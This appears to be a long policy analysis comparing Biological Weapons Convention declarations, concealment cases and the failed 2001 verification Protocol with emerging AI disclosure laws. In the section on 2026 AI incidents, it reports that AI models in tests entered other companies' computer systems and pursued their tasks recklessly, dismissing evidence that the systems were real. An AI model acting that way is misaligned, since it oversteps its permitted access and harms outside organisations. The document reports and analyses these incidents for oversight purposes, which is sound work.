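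In this example the fee gives a company a reason to stay off the list, and the fine is too small to outweigh it. Charging the missed fee twice would lower the chance of discovery needed for deterrence to about 46%. The statute lists "an amount equal to the assessments owed" among the penalties, and a court might read that as a second payment or only as recovery of the debt. Setting the daily fine as a percentage of revenue would be simpler. At 0.01% a day, a developer with revenue of $500 million would owe $50,000 a day, and the total would soon exceed any plausible fee.

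### The first year of California's law

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, so it offers the first evidence of how frontier developers respond to a legal duty in the United States. The evidence is limited because companies report incidents and internal risks in confidence and the state has not yet published its first annual report. There is no public count of filings like the one the ISU gives the BWC parties.

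The public documents are easier to track. Anthropic published a framework written for the law in December 2025, before the law required it. The major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, so the publication of these documents is weak evidence that the requirement had an effect. A better test is whether companies do what they promise in the documents.

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had treated the model as high-risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project argued that the company's framework therefore required safeguards against misaligned behaviour, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI denied breaking the law, saying its framework required those safeguards only when a model combined strong cyber abilities with the ability to work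 autonomously for long periods.

Under SB 53, OpenAI was accused of breaking the law, where previously an outsider could have accused it only of breaking a promise. But the dispute was over the meaning of a document that OpenAI had written and could rewrite. The BWC's forms have the same weakness where they leave a term such as "substantial proportion" undefined, though all the governments are interpreting a shared text. A developer that drafts its own commitments has good reason to word them loosely, and more reason if it can be fined for breaking them.

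*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes SB 53 as a way of generating evidence for later policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and public bodies gain powers to verify what the companies claim. In November 2026 California still had to make basic choices about the law, including how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. The paper also says the state would have to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The duty to report does not guarantee that, partly because the developer judges whether an event meets the definition.

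### What legal compulsion would change

The share of BWC parties that did not file in 2024, about 40%, is a poor guide to how many developers will fail to register in New York. A state can fine a company and a court can order it to hand over documents, but nobody can do either to a government that sends no CBM. Most of the parties that have never filed are also short of trained officials, while a large frontier developer can assign the job to a lawyer.

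The governments that file every year also support the objection. Nine of them have filed for 35 years without any threat of punishment, and they had the staff to do it. A large AI company has similar resources and also faces a penalty if it doesn't register. If OpenAI or Google failed to register, the reason would more likely be a deliberate legal challenge than neglect.

A legal duty to file would solve several of the problems that have kept BWC returns low. It would end the argument over whether filing is required and set a date for the first filing, which the BWC still lacks for new parties. The employee who compiles the declaration could point to a legal requirement when colleagues are slow to answer. Officials could pursue a company that stopped filing, whereas the ISU can only send another reminder. Making the CBMs legally binding, as some delegations want, would also settle whether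 states have to file, but it would not give Bhutan more staff or allow the ISU to impose fines.

The power to compel filing is much less effective when the state doesn't know a developer exists. New York must notify a company before fining it, and it cannot notify a company it doesn't know about. The ISU is better placed because every party to the treaty is on its list from the day it joins. The United States has perhaps five to ten frontier developers, so even one missing from New York's list would be a serious gap.

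A duty to file does not make the answers informative. A company can meet every deadline with a document that commits it to very little, just as a government can meet its obligation to the BWC by ticking a row of "nothing to declare" boxes. Penalties may even lead some developers to disclose less. Britain's declaration describes weapons work from before the period the form covers, and Russia told delegates in 2025 that it too supplies more than the forms require. Neither country risks a fine for a mistake in the extra material. Lawyers for a company that faces penalties would probably advise it to leave such material out, since an additional statement can only add to its liability.

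California's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith reduces that risk, and a registry could reduce it further by separating required answers from optional ones. It would still treat a false figure for training compute as an offence, but would exempt honest errors in voluntary notes about a model's weaknesses.

Making declarations legally binding also does not ensure that anyone reads them. Few of the officials in the ISU's survey regularly read other countries' declarations, although the system exists to inform them. New York's office announced its first full-time appointment less than four months before the registration deadline. If companies file on time and hear nothing back for several years, they will have little reason to put more care into the next declaration than the law requires.

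## Finding false and missing declarations

Three governments are known to have filed declarations that were false or left out important work, and in each case the truth took years to come out. The Soviet Union hid an illegal weapons programme, Iraq lied repeatedly to United Nations inspectors, and the United States omitted secret biodefence projects that it considered lawful.

### The Soviet Union and Russia

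Soviet diplomats helped create the system of declarations. At the 1986 review conference they offered to declare hazardous laboratories and the general direction of the research there, and they invited American colleagues to visit. A UNIDIR paper (1991) still credited the Soviet Union and the United States with leading, constructive roles at that conference.

By November 1986, two months after the conference, the Politburo (the Soviet Union's ruling committee) was discussing the weapons programme under the name "Special Problems". According to Leitenberg (2014), in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, officials proposed destroying the stockpiles but keeping everything else, including 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities. At least seven or eight of the plants could together have started making thousands of tons of germ agents within a year of an order.

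The Soviet Union, and later Russia, filed declarations every year from 1987. The forms had no questions about biodefence or past weapons work until 1991, so Soviet officials could complete the early ones without denying that their country had a weapons programme.

American and British intelligence agencies had collected considerable evidence about the Soviet programme by the mid-1980s. But it took a defector to get the attention of senior politicians, according to *The Trilateral Agreement* by David Kelly (2002), a British government microbiologist who took part in all the site visits that followed. The defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, reached Britain in October 1989, two years after the first Soviet declaration. He had directed one of the four main institutes of Biopreparat, the programme's nominally civilian arm, according to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland.

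In March 1990 Britain and the United States asked Moscow to end the programme. Their leaders and officials pressed Moscow on it as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991. Leitenberg found that the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, knew the programme existed but repeatedly denied it to President Bush and Prime Minister Thatcher.

Gorbachev agreed to let an American and British team visit four Biopreparat institutes in January 1991. Officials kept the visitors out of some rooms by claiming the rooms were under quarantine. At one institute, senior staff contradicted technicians who had admitted working on smallpox. At Pasechnik's old institute, the hosts said milling machines were for grinding salt. Kelly wrote that the visits matched what the intelligence agencies already believed but produced no "smoking gun". Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part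 on the Soviet side, defected in 1992 and confirmed that the hosts had deceived the visitors.

Under American pressure, President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. Russia's deputy foreign minister, Grigory Berdennikov, said banned work had continued from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. CISSM (2019) called the admission the only one of its kind by a superpower since the Second World War.

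Russia also filed a declaration that year on the new Form F, which asked about past weapons programmes. Britain and the United States found the declaration inadequate. In a joint statement that September, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Russia agreed to clarify it. The three governments also planned to consider a confidential exchange about past programmes "not recorded in detail" in their declarations.

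In that exchange, Britain and the United States gave confidential accounts of their former weapons programmes in April 1994, and Russia gave nothing in return. Russia's presentation that October fell far short of what the two countries expected, and the talks stopped in 1996. Kelly blamed the failure largely on Russia's refusal to give a complete account and on the visitors' lack of access to military sites. He also considered Form F too minimal to show how large a past programme was or what it achieved.

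Nobody outside Russia can say exactly how much the 1992 declaration left out. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that in 2014 the main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders, the official documents were still secret, and senior Russian officials had gone back to claiming that the programme was purely defensive. Most of what is known comes from former Biopreparat employees, who had no access to the highest-level decisions. The defectors could therefore prove that Moscow had lied, but they could not give a full account of the programme.

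### Iraq's "full, final and complete" disclosures

Iraq signed the BWC in 1972 but ratified it only in June 1991, according to UNMOVIC, a United Nations inspection body. It therefore owed the other parties no declarations while it was making biological weapons. Iraq later falsified declarations that the Security Council required after the 1991 Gulf War, when it ordered Iraq to disclose its weapons programmes to the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), whose inspectors checked what Iraq wrote.

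In May 1992 and again in March 1995, Iraq submitted what it called a full, final and complete disclosure of its biological work. Both described a small defensive research programme that had employed ten people and ended in 1990.

Import records undermined this account. In late 1994 UNSCOM discovered that an Iraqi state agency had bought large quantities of growth media, the nutrients used to grow bacteria in laboratories. The Middle East Policy Council's *New Era Threat* called this the inspectors' first breakthrough. The agency had imported almost 39 tonnes in 1988 alone, according to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (April 1995). Iraq said the media were for hospitals, but by its own figures its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. At that rate, the 1988 imports would have lasted about 195 years, though the manufacturer guaranteed them for only four or five.

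Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. It said the 17 tonnes that inspectors couldn't find had gone to regional hospitals, where rioters had destroyed them after the war. But inspectors learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990. The health ministry had also kept buying media in small packages throughout, as though it didn't know about the enormous supply. When UNSCOM asked for records, Iraq produced documents it later admitted it had "recreated".

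Inspectors also doubted Iraq's claim that it had built the Al Hakam site to make animal feed. The plans included expensive air filters that a feed plant wouldn't need. Iraq had never publicly announced the plant, though it would have been one of the largest of its kind in the world. Iraq had also lied on an import form about where a fermenter was going.

But visits to Al Hakam hadn't settled the matter. CBW Events describes a 1994 report which concluded that the site could not be used to make biological weapons because it lacked proper containment, and that UNSCOM already knew everything important about Iraq's biological activities.

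In February 1995, UNSCOM confronted Iraq with its conclusion that the country had produced biological weapons and had built Al Hakam for that purpose. Iraq "continued to deny flatly and categorically any biological weapons activities", according to a UN report quoted by FAS. Iraq then filed the March disclosure, which contradicted the evidence so plainly that inspectors saw no point in checking it.

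Iraq changed its account quickly that summer, as the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995) of October recounts. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had run an offensive programme and produced two agents, but denied putting them into weapons. It repeated the denial in a formal disclosure on 4 August. Three days later General Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes for long periods, left Baghdad for Jordan. On 17 August Iraq withdrew the disclosure and admitted that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads. UNSCOM took possession of a large collection of documents on 20 August.

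The import records were a major reason for the July admission, which came before the defection. Iraq was also bargaining, since it had offered to discuss its biological work if it saw progress towards lifting sanctions. Iraq almost certainly made the August admission because it feared what Kamel would reveal.

Even after that, Iraq's accounts were unreliable. It produced a new disclosure in June 1996 after submitting drafts and taking UNSCOM's comments into account, according to its own *A Factual Report about Iraq's Implementation of its obligations under para (22)*. Commenting on drafts is risky because each comment can reveal what the inspectors know, and the next draft can be written to fit it. The Washington Institute's *Iraq's Biological Warfare Program* pointed out that another disclosure, in September 1997, was wrong about when and where Iraq had destroyed certain warheads. UNSCOM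 still couldn't verify Iraq's biological declaration as a whole when it reported to the United Nations (1999).

These gaps were weaker evidence about what Iraq was doing at the time, because a government can lie about an old weapons programme without having restarted it. The Iraq Survey Group, which investigated after the 2003 invasion, found no direct evidence that Iraq had used its home-made growth media to produce anthrax after 1991, though several sources told the group that civilian work at Al Hakam had served as cover for the plant's equipment.

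### The American projects

The United States has filed unusually detailed declarations. One analysis of 1998 data counted 18 declared biodefence facilities, 1,063 full- and part-time staff and annual spending of about $88 million. But on 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the Protocol, journalists at *The New York Times* reported on secret projects that the country had never declared.

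*Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes the projects. In Project Clear Vision, which began in 1997, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small production plant in the Nevada desert from equipment sold on the open market, and workers there grew a harmless substitute for anthrax. The agency wanted to know whether the purchases would form a pattern that could reveal a secret weapons plant, and it found no such pattern.

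A third project would have created a modified strain of anthrax to test whether the army's vaccine worked against it. The Pentagon approved this work only in October 2001, so it could not have appeared in earlier declarations. That December the press also learned that army scientists in Utah had been making small amounts of dried anthrax since the early 1990s to test detectors and decontamination methods.

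The declarations were not public at the time. Rissanen (2002), in *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*, relied on diplomats who told her that the United States had left the projects out.

American officials argued that the projects were legal because the treaty allows work for protective purposes. The bomblet lacked a fuse and other parts it needed to work as a weapon. The Nevada plant was never meant to produce a real germ weapon. Officials also said that publishing details would show enemies where American defences were weak.

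Critics replied that building delivery devices and production plants is widely accepted as a warning sign of an offensive programme. Whether the treaty allows such work depends on its purpose, so a government that hides it gives others little reason to believe the purpose is defensive. Zanders and colleagues added that the American position would help suspect states explain away their own similar work. Several of those states denied any interest in biological weapons after the press reports.

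The legal argument, even if correct, doesn't explain why the projects were missing from the declarations. Governments use Form A to describe their biodefence programmes, so work that is lawful because it is defensive belongs on it. A lawyer might have justified the omission by citing the rule that a facility needs its own sheet only if it devotes a "substantial proportion" of its resources to biodefence, since Project Bacchus cost $1.6 million, less than 2% of a year's declared spending. But the United States could have named the projects and their general aims without revealing any results.

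### What exposed the hidden work

A defector exposed the hidden Soviet work and a group of journalists exposed the American work, with no help from the declarations. Iraq's declarations, however, supplied half of the evidence against it. Inspectors could show that 39 tonnes of growth media was far too much for Iraq's hospitals because Iraq had told them how little the hospitals used.

A declaration only sometimes proves concealment once the truth is known. Iraq's declarations clearly did. The American declarations left out some projects, but the omissions did not show that those projects were illegal. The early Soviet forms prove even less, because they had no question about weapons work. The best evidence of Soviet deception is what Gorbachev told foreign leaders and what officials told the visiting inspectors. Russia's 1992 declaration even helped its critics, because they could ask about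 specific gaps in it.

These three cases can't be used to estimate how often outsiders miss a false declaration, because all three were exposed. Exposure took years. The first defector arrived more than 14 years after the Soviet Union began violating the treaty. Project Clear Vision remained secret for about four years. Iraq concealed its programme for more than four years, even with inspectors in the country.

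Large hidden programmes are also easier to detect than small ones. Iraq bought so much growth media that its suppliers' records revealed its weapons programme, while Project Bacchus bought too little to attract attention. In AI, purchase records would likewise be far more likely to reveal a new data centre than a small team adapting an existing model.

### The AI incidents of 2026

In 2026 several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered other organisations' computer systems during tests. These disclosures are the best recent evidence of what developers will report about their own failures.

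Anthropic disclosed four incidents between 30 July and 9 September. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, explained that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models dismissed evidence that the systems were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt by the models to hide what they had done.

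British government testers reported an incident that was not one of Anthropic's four. CNN reported in August, in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, that Meta had confirmed that one of its models had entered another company's systems. *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google had confirmed that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies. A company that confirms an incident to a journalist may not have planned to announce it, or it may have, so these confirmations are weaker evidence about candour than a report that a company publishes unprompted.

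Anthropic's disclosures show that a company will sometimes publish embarrassing facts about itself, which specialists on the bioweapons declarations don't expect governments to do. But each incident it disclosed involved an outside organisation that might have noticed the intrusion, and a company that expects to be found out has a good reason to disclose first. A company has less reason to report a model that misbehaved entirely inside its own systems, where only its employees could know.

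An outside organisation can also confirm only part of a company's account. Its records might show when a model got into its systems and what it did there, but they would not show why, or whether the company is right that the model wasn't trying to hide anything.

The publication dates are weak evidence of how quickly the companies acted. Anthropic made its disclosures over about six weeks, but the delay that matters to a regulator starts with the incident. Because New York's 72-hour deadline runs from discovery, a company that takes three months to discover a reportable incident and reports it two days later has met the deadline. An incident form should therefore include the dates of the incident and its discovery, and the name of whoever discovered it.

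New York's law would not require companies to report many such incidents. An intrusion that injures nobody, causes limited damage and involves no deception by the model fits none of the law's categories of critical safety incident.

### Four kinds of faulty declaration

A declaration can be wrong because the declarer lied, left something out, didn't know the truth or interpreted the question narrowly. These can look the same on the form, but officials need to tell them apart because a company that made an honest mistake should not be treated like one that lied.

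Suppose a registry requires companies to list every model trained with more than 5 × 10²⁵ operations and give each model's total. One company's model took 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations to train, just above the American states' threshold of 10²⁶. The company could report 9.9 × 10²⁵ because it is lying, because a fault in its logs lost some of the operations, or because its lawyers decided not to count the 5 × 10²⁴ operations used to generate training data. It could also leave the model off the list.

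| Fault | What the official first sees | Evidence that could identify it later |
|---|---|---|
| Lie | 9.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold | An internal record of the true total from before the filing |
| Omission | A list without the model | A cloud provider's bill or an employee's account |
| Honest ignorance | 9.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold | Internal records with the same mistake |
| Narrow reading | 9.9 × 10²⁵, below the threshold | A calculation or legal memo that leaves out the data-generation work |

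Officials would also need to check claims of ignorance. After Kamel defected, Iraq's government said he had hidden the weapons information from its senior leaders. A company could blame a departed executive or a single engineer. Officials would need to find out who had seen the correct figure before the company filed. If the directors never saw it but the head of training did, the company can hardly claim it didn't know.

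An omission is the hardest fault to notice, because the official has no statement to compare with other records. It is also hard to classify once found, because the company may have forgotten the model, hidden it or decided that it didn't need to be declared.

Narrow interpretations are the easiest to expose. The form could ask how the company calculated each total and what it left out. A company with an honest but narrow interpretation would then have to explain it, and officials could accept or reject it. If the company said it had left nothing out, it could no longer defend the figure as a matter of interpretation.

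An honest company may still fail to declare an incident because it hasn't found it. An official can therefore ask whether the company has searched the records of its past tests for intrusions, and how many tests the search covered. A report of no incidents is reassuring if the company checked every test, but has almost no value if it never looked.

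## Why the bioweapons inspection protocol was rejected in 2001

In the early 1990s, discoveries about the Soviet and Iraqi programmes persuaded many governments that the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) needed more than declarations nobody checked. From 1995 they negotiated a Protocol that would have made declarations mandatory and created an international organisation to visit declared sites and investigate accusations. The United States rejected the draft on 25 July 2001, and the talks have not resumed.

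### From an expert study to the chairman's text

Some governments wanted to start negotiating at the 1991 review conference. *The BWC Protocol* (Ward, 2004) recounts that the United States blocked them because it thought verifying the treaty was extraordinarily difficult at best and beyond the reach of any international body. The parties instead asked a group of scientific experts, known as VEREX, to study which verification measures might be feasible. The study ran through 1992 and 1993, and Ward called its results vague and inconclusive. For governments that wanted a Protocol, the study was mainly useful for keeping the subject open until American policy changed.

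President Clinton's administration changed the US position. Like their predecessors, Clinton's officials doubted that anyone could fully verify the bioweapons ban, but they concluded that a weaker agreement could still deter violations by making biological work more open. In September 1994, a special conference of the treaty's parties created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate such an agreement.

The group's mandate combined competing aims. Western governments wanted measures to promote compliance, Russia insisted on defining the treaty's terms, and developing countries insisted on measures to promote trade and scientific cooperation. The group worked by consensus, so any of them could hold up the text until it got what it wanted.

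In 1995 Russia proposed definitions of more than a dozen terms, including "biological weapon" and "hostile purposes". A Canadian delegate asked, with some irony, whether the Soviet Union had violated the BWC only because it did not know what the words meant. Russia also wanted to set quantities of germs and toxins below which a facility would count as compliant. The treaty has no such threshold, because it bans any amount held for a hostile purpose. Under a limit of 10 grams per facility, a government could have kept almost a kilogram across 100 facilities that all counted as compliant.

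Iran, India, Pakistan and China led a campaign against export controls. They wanted to let an independent panel overrule governments that refused to sell biological equipment abroad, and to abolish the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their export controls. In 1999 the Non-Aligned Movement, a bloc of developing countries, proposed that visits to give technical help could replace the random visits meant to check declarations. If enough laboratories had asked for help in a given year, there would have been no random visits.

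By early 2001 the draft was 343 pages long, with square brackets around the disputed wording. The group's chairman, Tibor Tóth, circulated his own compromise on 30 March. He took the definition of biological weapons from the treaty itself and proposed that at least half of each year's visits be random.

### How the Protocol would have worked

Pearson, Dando and Sims (2001), three academics at British universities who supported the chairman's text, went through it article by article in *The Composite Protocol Text*.

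Under the Protocol, each state would have declared its past programmes within 180 days of entry into force, and its current biodefence work and most relevant facilities by 30 April each year. Tóth kept these lists short, for example by leaving out high-containment and plant-disease laboratories with less than 100 square metres of working area. Several European governments expected to declare tens of facilities each, whereas Britain had declared more than 550 plants under the chemical weapons treaty.

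Under the protocol, a government whose annual declaration was six months late would have lost access to other countries' declarations. The new organisation's Executive Council could have added other penalties, and two more would have applied automatically after a year. Losing access would have mattered only to governments that read those declarations, and few governments study the current ones closely.

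The organisation's staff, the Technical Secretariat, would have analysed the declarations and asked the state concerned about anything ambiguous or missing. If letters and a meeting failed to settle the question, the state could have invited the staff to visit the facility. If it did not invite them, the Director-General would have reported to the Executive Council, which could have ordered a visit.

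The Director-General would have had less power over a facility that a state had left out of its declaration, because he could only have asked the state to declare it. Another government could have demanded an explanation, but only if it knew that the facility existed. The clarification procedure would therefore have been better at checking whether declarations were correct than whether they were complete.

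Randomly selected visits had the same limit, since the staff could draw only from the declared facilities. These visits were meant to check that a declaration matched what a facility did, and to encourage governments to file complete declarations. The host government would have decided how much of the building and its records the visitors could see.

The text also limited the number of visits:

- The organisation could make at most 120 visits of all kinds in a year, of which 60 to 90 would normally be random.
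- No state would receive more than seven random visits in a year, and every state with declared facilities would receive at least two in five years.
- No facility would receive more than three random visits in five years.

Suppose a country declared 60 facilities and received the maximum of seven random visits every year. Each facility would have had about a 12% chance of a visit in any one year and about a 46% chance of at least one in five years. An undeclared facility would have had no chance of a random visit.

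A government that suspected a violation could have asked for an investigation. The Executive Council would have voted on the request, under rules that depended on the accusation and on where the investigators wanted to go.

| Subject of the investigation | Place | When it would go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged use of biological weapons | The accuser's own territory | Unless three-quarters of those voting objected |
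| Alleged use of biological weapons | Another party's territory | Unless a majority objected |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | The accuser's own territory | Unless two-thirds objected |
| Suspicious outbreak of disease | Another party's territory | Only if a majority approved |
| Suspect facility | Any party's territory | Only if a majority approved |

Under the Protocol, a foreign government that wanted to investigate an outbreak like the 1979 anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk would have needed a majority of the Council. If all 51 members voted, 26 would have had to side against the Soviet Union. Even then, the host government would have had the final say over what the investigators could see.

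The Protocol would have divided the Council's 51 seats among six regional groups, with 12 for Western countries and 11 for Africa. A separate committee of 57 states would have overseen scientific cooperation, which developing countries had demanded. The Protocol would have come into force after 65 states, including a minimum number from each region, had ratified it, so no single country could have blocked it by refusing.

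### The American case against it

Ambassador Donald Mahley, the chief American negotiator, announced the rejection in Geneva. He argued that the Protocol would not improve the ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter violators, and would put national security and business secrets at risk (full statement in *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would "Not Achieve its Objectives"*, State Department, International Information Programs, 2001).

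He began his technical argument by pointing out that someone could make a biological weapon in many places. The Americans estimated that the United States alone had thousands of relevant facilities, possibly tens of thousands, and that these frequently opened, closed and moved. Chemical weapons were easier to monitor because only a limited number of recognisable plants made the main ingredients. Omitting one of those plants from a country's declaration was therefore suspicious, while omitting a small biology laboratory usually would not be.

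The Protocol would therefore have covered what Mahley called an almost randomly selected set of facilities, and inspectors would have visited a random sample of that set, which he called "twice-removed randomness". For example, if 10,000 American facilities were relevant and the government declared 60, seven visits a year would have reached 0.07% of the relevant facilities. Most visits would also have gone to countries with large biotechnology industries, and he thought those countries were the least likely to be building weapons.

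Mahley also thought that a short list of declarable facilities would let a violator hide its work in a facility it had no duty to declare, while a list long enough to prevent this would expose the biodefence work of honest states. The United States had the largest biodefence programme that any participant had described, so it had the most to lose from such exposure.

His argument about business secrets was more specific. A visitor who learned a plant's total capacity could estimate the size of its market and its likely profits, and the layout of ordinary equipment could reveal how the company kept its costs down. The Protocol would have let companies restrict what visitors saw, but a company that did so extensively might seem to be hiding a weapons programme, and a rival or hostile government could exploit that suspicion. The American pharmaceutical industry had lobbied against the Protocol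 on similar grounds.

Some of these dangers seem exaggerated for random visits, because the host government would have controlled access. That control also supports Mahley's claim that visitors would have had almost no chance of finding anything at a guilty facility. He said the United States had considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce useful, accurate or complete information. He cited no practice visits or other trials as evidence.

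Mahley also objected on grounds that had little to do with inspection. He said parts of the text conflicted with what the United States needed for Senate ratification. He complained that some delegations were using the talks to attack export controls, and that one had asked that week to delete references to confidential business information from the text.

### How the talks ended

A State Department official said the Bush administration's review had found 37 problems with the text. Other governments could not save the Protocol by fixing them, because Mahley had ruled out supporting it "even with changes". *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, by Whitehair and Brugger, quotes an official in Geneva who said the United States was the only country at the session that did not support the Protocol.

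The other governments could have tried to finish the treaty alone, since it did not need American ratification to come into force, but most were unwilling to continue. They spent the rest of the session on a report about the negotiations, but failed to agree on it because they were divided over whether it should blame the United States, even indirectly.

At the review conference that began in November 2001, John Bolton, who led the American delegation, named countries that the United States accused of violating the BWC. On the last day, 7 December, his delegation proposed formally ending the Ad Hoc Group and holding annual meetings instead. No other country favoured ending the group's mandate, and the parties suspended the conference for a year.

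Brugger's *BWC Conference Suspended After Controversial End* reports conflicting accounts from American and European officials of what had gone wrong. One European official called the late proposal "sabotage". A State Department official said the conference was already in trouble because Iran and others resisted American demands that its final declaration mention violations. The official added that European and non-aligned governments had used the proposal as an excuse to blame Washington.

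### What the Protocol's supporters replied

Supporters compared the Protocol with the existing BWC system, in which governments filed patchy declarations or none, and no organisation analysed them or visited the sites. Pearson and colleagues argued that the Protocol did not have to detect every violation to be an improvement.

They compared judging compliance to a jigsaw puzzle. An observer can recognise the picture without having every piece, as long as the available pieces all belong to it. A declaration, a visit, a scientific paper and an import record would each supply a few pieces, and a government hiding a programme would have to make them all fit together. Iraq had failed to do this, because its account of the growth media its hospitals used did not match its imports.

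Another aim was to make a violator less certain of escaping detection. If a government declared the buildings it used for a secret programme, visitors might arrive at any of them, and the staff would need a convincing cover story. If it left them out, a defector or a satellite photograph could expose the omission, which would breach the Protocol and be easier to prove than the purpose of the work.

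This argument is stronger for a large programme than for a small one. In the country with 60 declared facilities and seven random visits a year, a programme using three of those facilities would have had about a 32% chance of a visit in one year and an 85% chance over five years. The Soviet programme had used 40 to 50 facilities. A visit might not have exposed the work, but officials would have had to prepare every site for one, and so tell more people what to hide.

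Supporters also had an answer to "twice-removed randomness". Tóth's triggers selected biodefence sites, the most secure laboratories and certain production plants, not random facilities. Pearson and colleagues thought the work at these sites was most relevant to the treaty. Mahley was still right that a violator could move its work to a facility that met none of the triggers. The Protocol's only remedy for that was an investigation, which required someone else to discover the work and enough votes in the Council.

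### Three explanations for the failure

People disagree about whether the Protocol failed because nobody can verify biology, because this particular text was too weak, or because powerful governments did not want inspectors.

There is good evidence that compliance with a bioweapons ban is hard to verify. Visitors to Soviet institutes in 1991 found no conclusive proof of a weapons programme, even with a defector's account to guide them. But inspectors in Iraq concluded in February 1995 that Iraq had made biological weapons, months before it admitted doing so. Even with much stronger powers than the Protocol would have provided, they could not confirm that Iraq's later declarations were complete. These cases suggest that inspectors with strong powers and outside records can detect a large programme but cannot prove that a country has none.

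The Clinton administration accepted that verification would be difficult and negotiated anyway, so the difficulty alone does not explain the rejection. Secretary of State Colin Powell said Clinton's team would probably have rejected the final text as well. Elisa Harris, who had coordinated biological weapons policy for Clinton's National Security Council, replied that the team would have "embraced" the Protocol. Both were defending their own administration's record. If Harris was right, two administrations with much the same technical evidence reached opposite conclusions about whether the benefits of partial verification outweighed its drawbacks.

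The text was weak in places. It left decisions about access to the host government and allowed only a few visits a year. American negotiators were partly responsible, as Mahley acknowledged that the United States had demanded several elements of the biodefence provisions. But weakness does not appear to have been the main American objection, because Mahley said that more intrusive inspections would only have increased the risk to legitimate American activities.

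The evidence that powerful governments wanted to avoid inspection is strongest for Russia. Russia first proposed that only the United Nations Security Council, where it has a veto, could authorise investigations of suspected violations. It later proposed excluding evidence from defectors such as Vladimir Pasechnik. It also opposed investigating suspicious outbreaks. When the Americans mentioned the outbreak at Sverdlovsk, the Russian delegation blamed tainted meat, although President Yeltsin had already admitted to illegal work there. China and Iran also wanted to restrict investigations, though Ward found their motives harder to judge.

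Mahley said the United States rejected the protocol partly to protect biodefence secrets. Six weeks after his statement, the press revealed biodefence projects that the country had left out of its declarations, at least one of which had begun during the talks. Mandatory declarations and visits would have made such projects harder to keep secret, though no public evidence shows that these projects caused the rejection.

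The three explanations are compatible. The United States had less to gain from the Protocol because biology is hard to verify, and more to lose because it had a large biodefence programme and drug industry. A smaller country with no secret projects had little to lose by accepting the same text, which may be why so many did.

Ward argued that the talks would have failed even without the American decision, because Russia, Iran and others would have held out for terms the West could not accept. Mahley's complaints partly support this, since they show that delegations were still attacking export controls in the final week. The official in Geneva who said that the United States was alone in opposing the Protocol gave a very different account. Neither account can be tested, because the United States rejected the Protocol before any other government had to make a final choice.

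### Verification returns to the agenda

For two decades the parties did not negotiate on verification. CBW Events reported that in 2021 the United States itself proposed a working group on strengthening the treaty, which could consider measures to "enhance assurance of compliance". The 2022 review conference set up the Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention, which covers seven topics, including verification, and can consider legally binding measures. It works by consensus, as the Ad Hoc Group did.

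The BWC Working Group chairman's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025) proposed another working group rather than a new Protocol. The new group would spend several years discussing mandatory declarations, on-site and off-site checks, investigations and a possible new organisation. The draft described the existing declarations as a complement to verification, not a substitute. It also encouraged governments to try out possible measures with industry. Such trials could show whether visitors can check a plant without learning its business secrets, a point the two sides disputed in 2001.

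Under that draft, the new group would report to the review conference expected in 2032, unless the parties called a special conference sooner. If negotiations on a treaty text began then and took six and a half years, as the Ad Hoc Group's did, governments would have a text in about 2039.

In September 2025 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the BWC. American diplomats later encouraged other countries to join the initiative, according to *Biological weapons and health security threats*, a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

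AI could help assemble the jigsaw that Pearson and colleagues described by comparing declarations with trade records, scientific papers and satellite images. It could find contradictions far faster than the ISU's staff of four, and could have flagged that Iraq's imports of growth media did not match its hospitals' needs. But someone would still have to obtain the import records, and a government could refuse to hand over records from inside its plants. AI would make evidence easier to analyse, but it would not give anyone the right to collect it, which governments fought over in the 1990s.

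According to CBW Events, negotiators had agreed on about half of the Working Group's report by December 2025, and an extra session in February 2026 brought only modest gains. When they met again in August, the chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, lost patience with delegates who rejected wording they had accepted in informal talks. He ended the first day early and told them to go home and think about whether they wanted to be serious.

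Work went faster once small groups took over the disputed subjects. The Dutch diplomat who led the talks on verification found a compromise based on the treaty's first article. The proposed group would discuss banned activities, then germs and toxins and their quantities, then equipment and means of delivery. According to the United Nations transcript for 21 August, the delegates accepted this wording without objection. By the end of the session they had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5% of the report.

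The remaining disagreements, which could still prevent agreement, included trade sanctions, who may pay into a fund for technical assistance, and whether the new bodies should themselves work by consensus. The United States had also raised questions that week about the words "legally-binding" in the verification section. Iran and Russia had been the main objectors at recent sessions, and a week before the August meeting their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely on the BWC, CBW Events noted.

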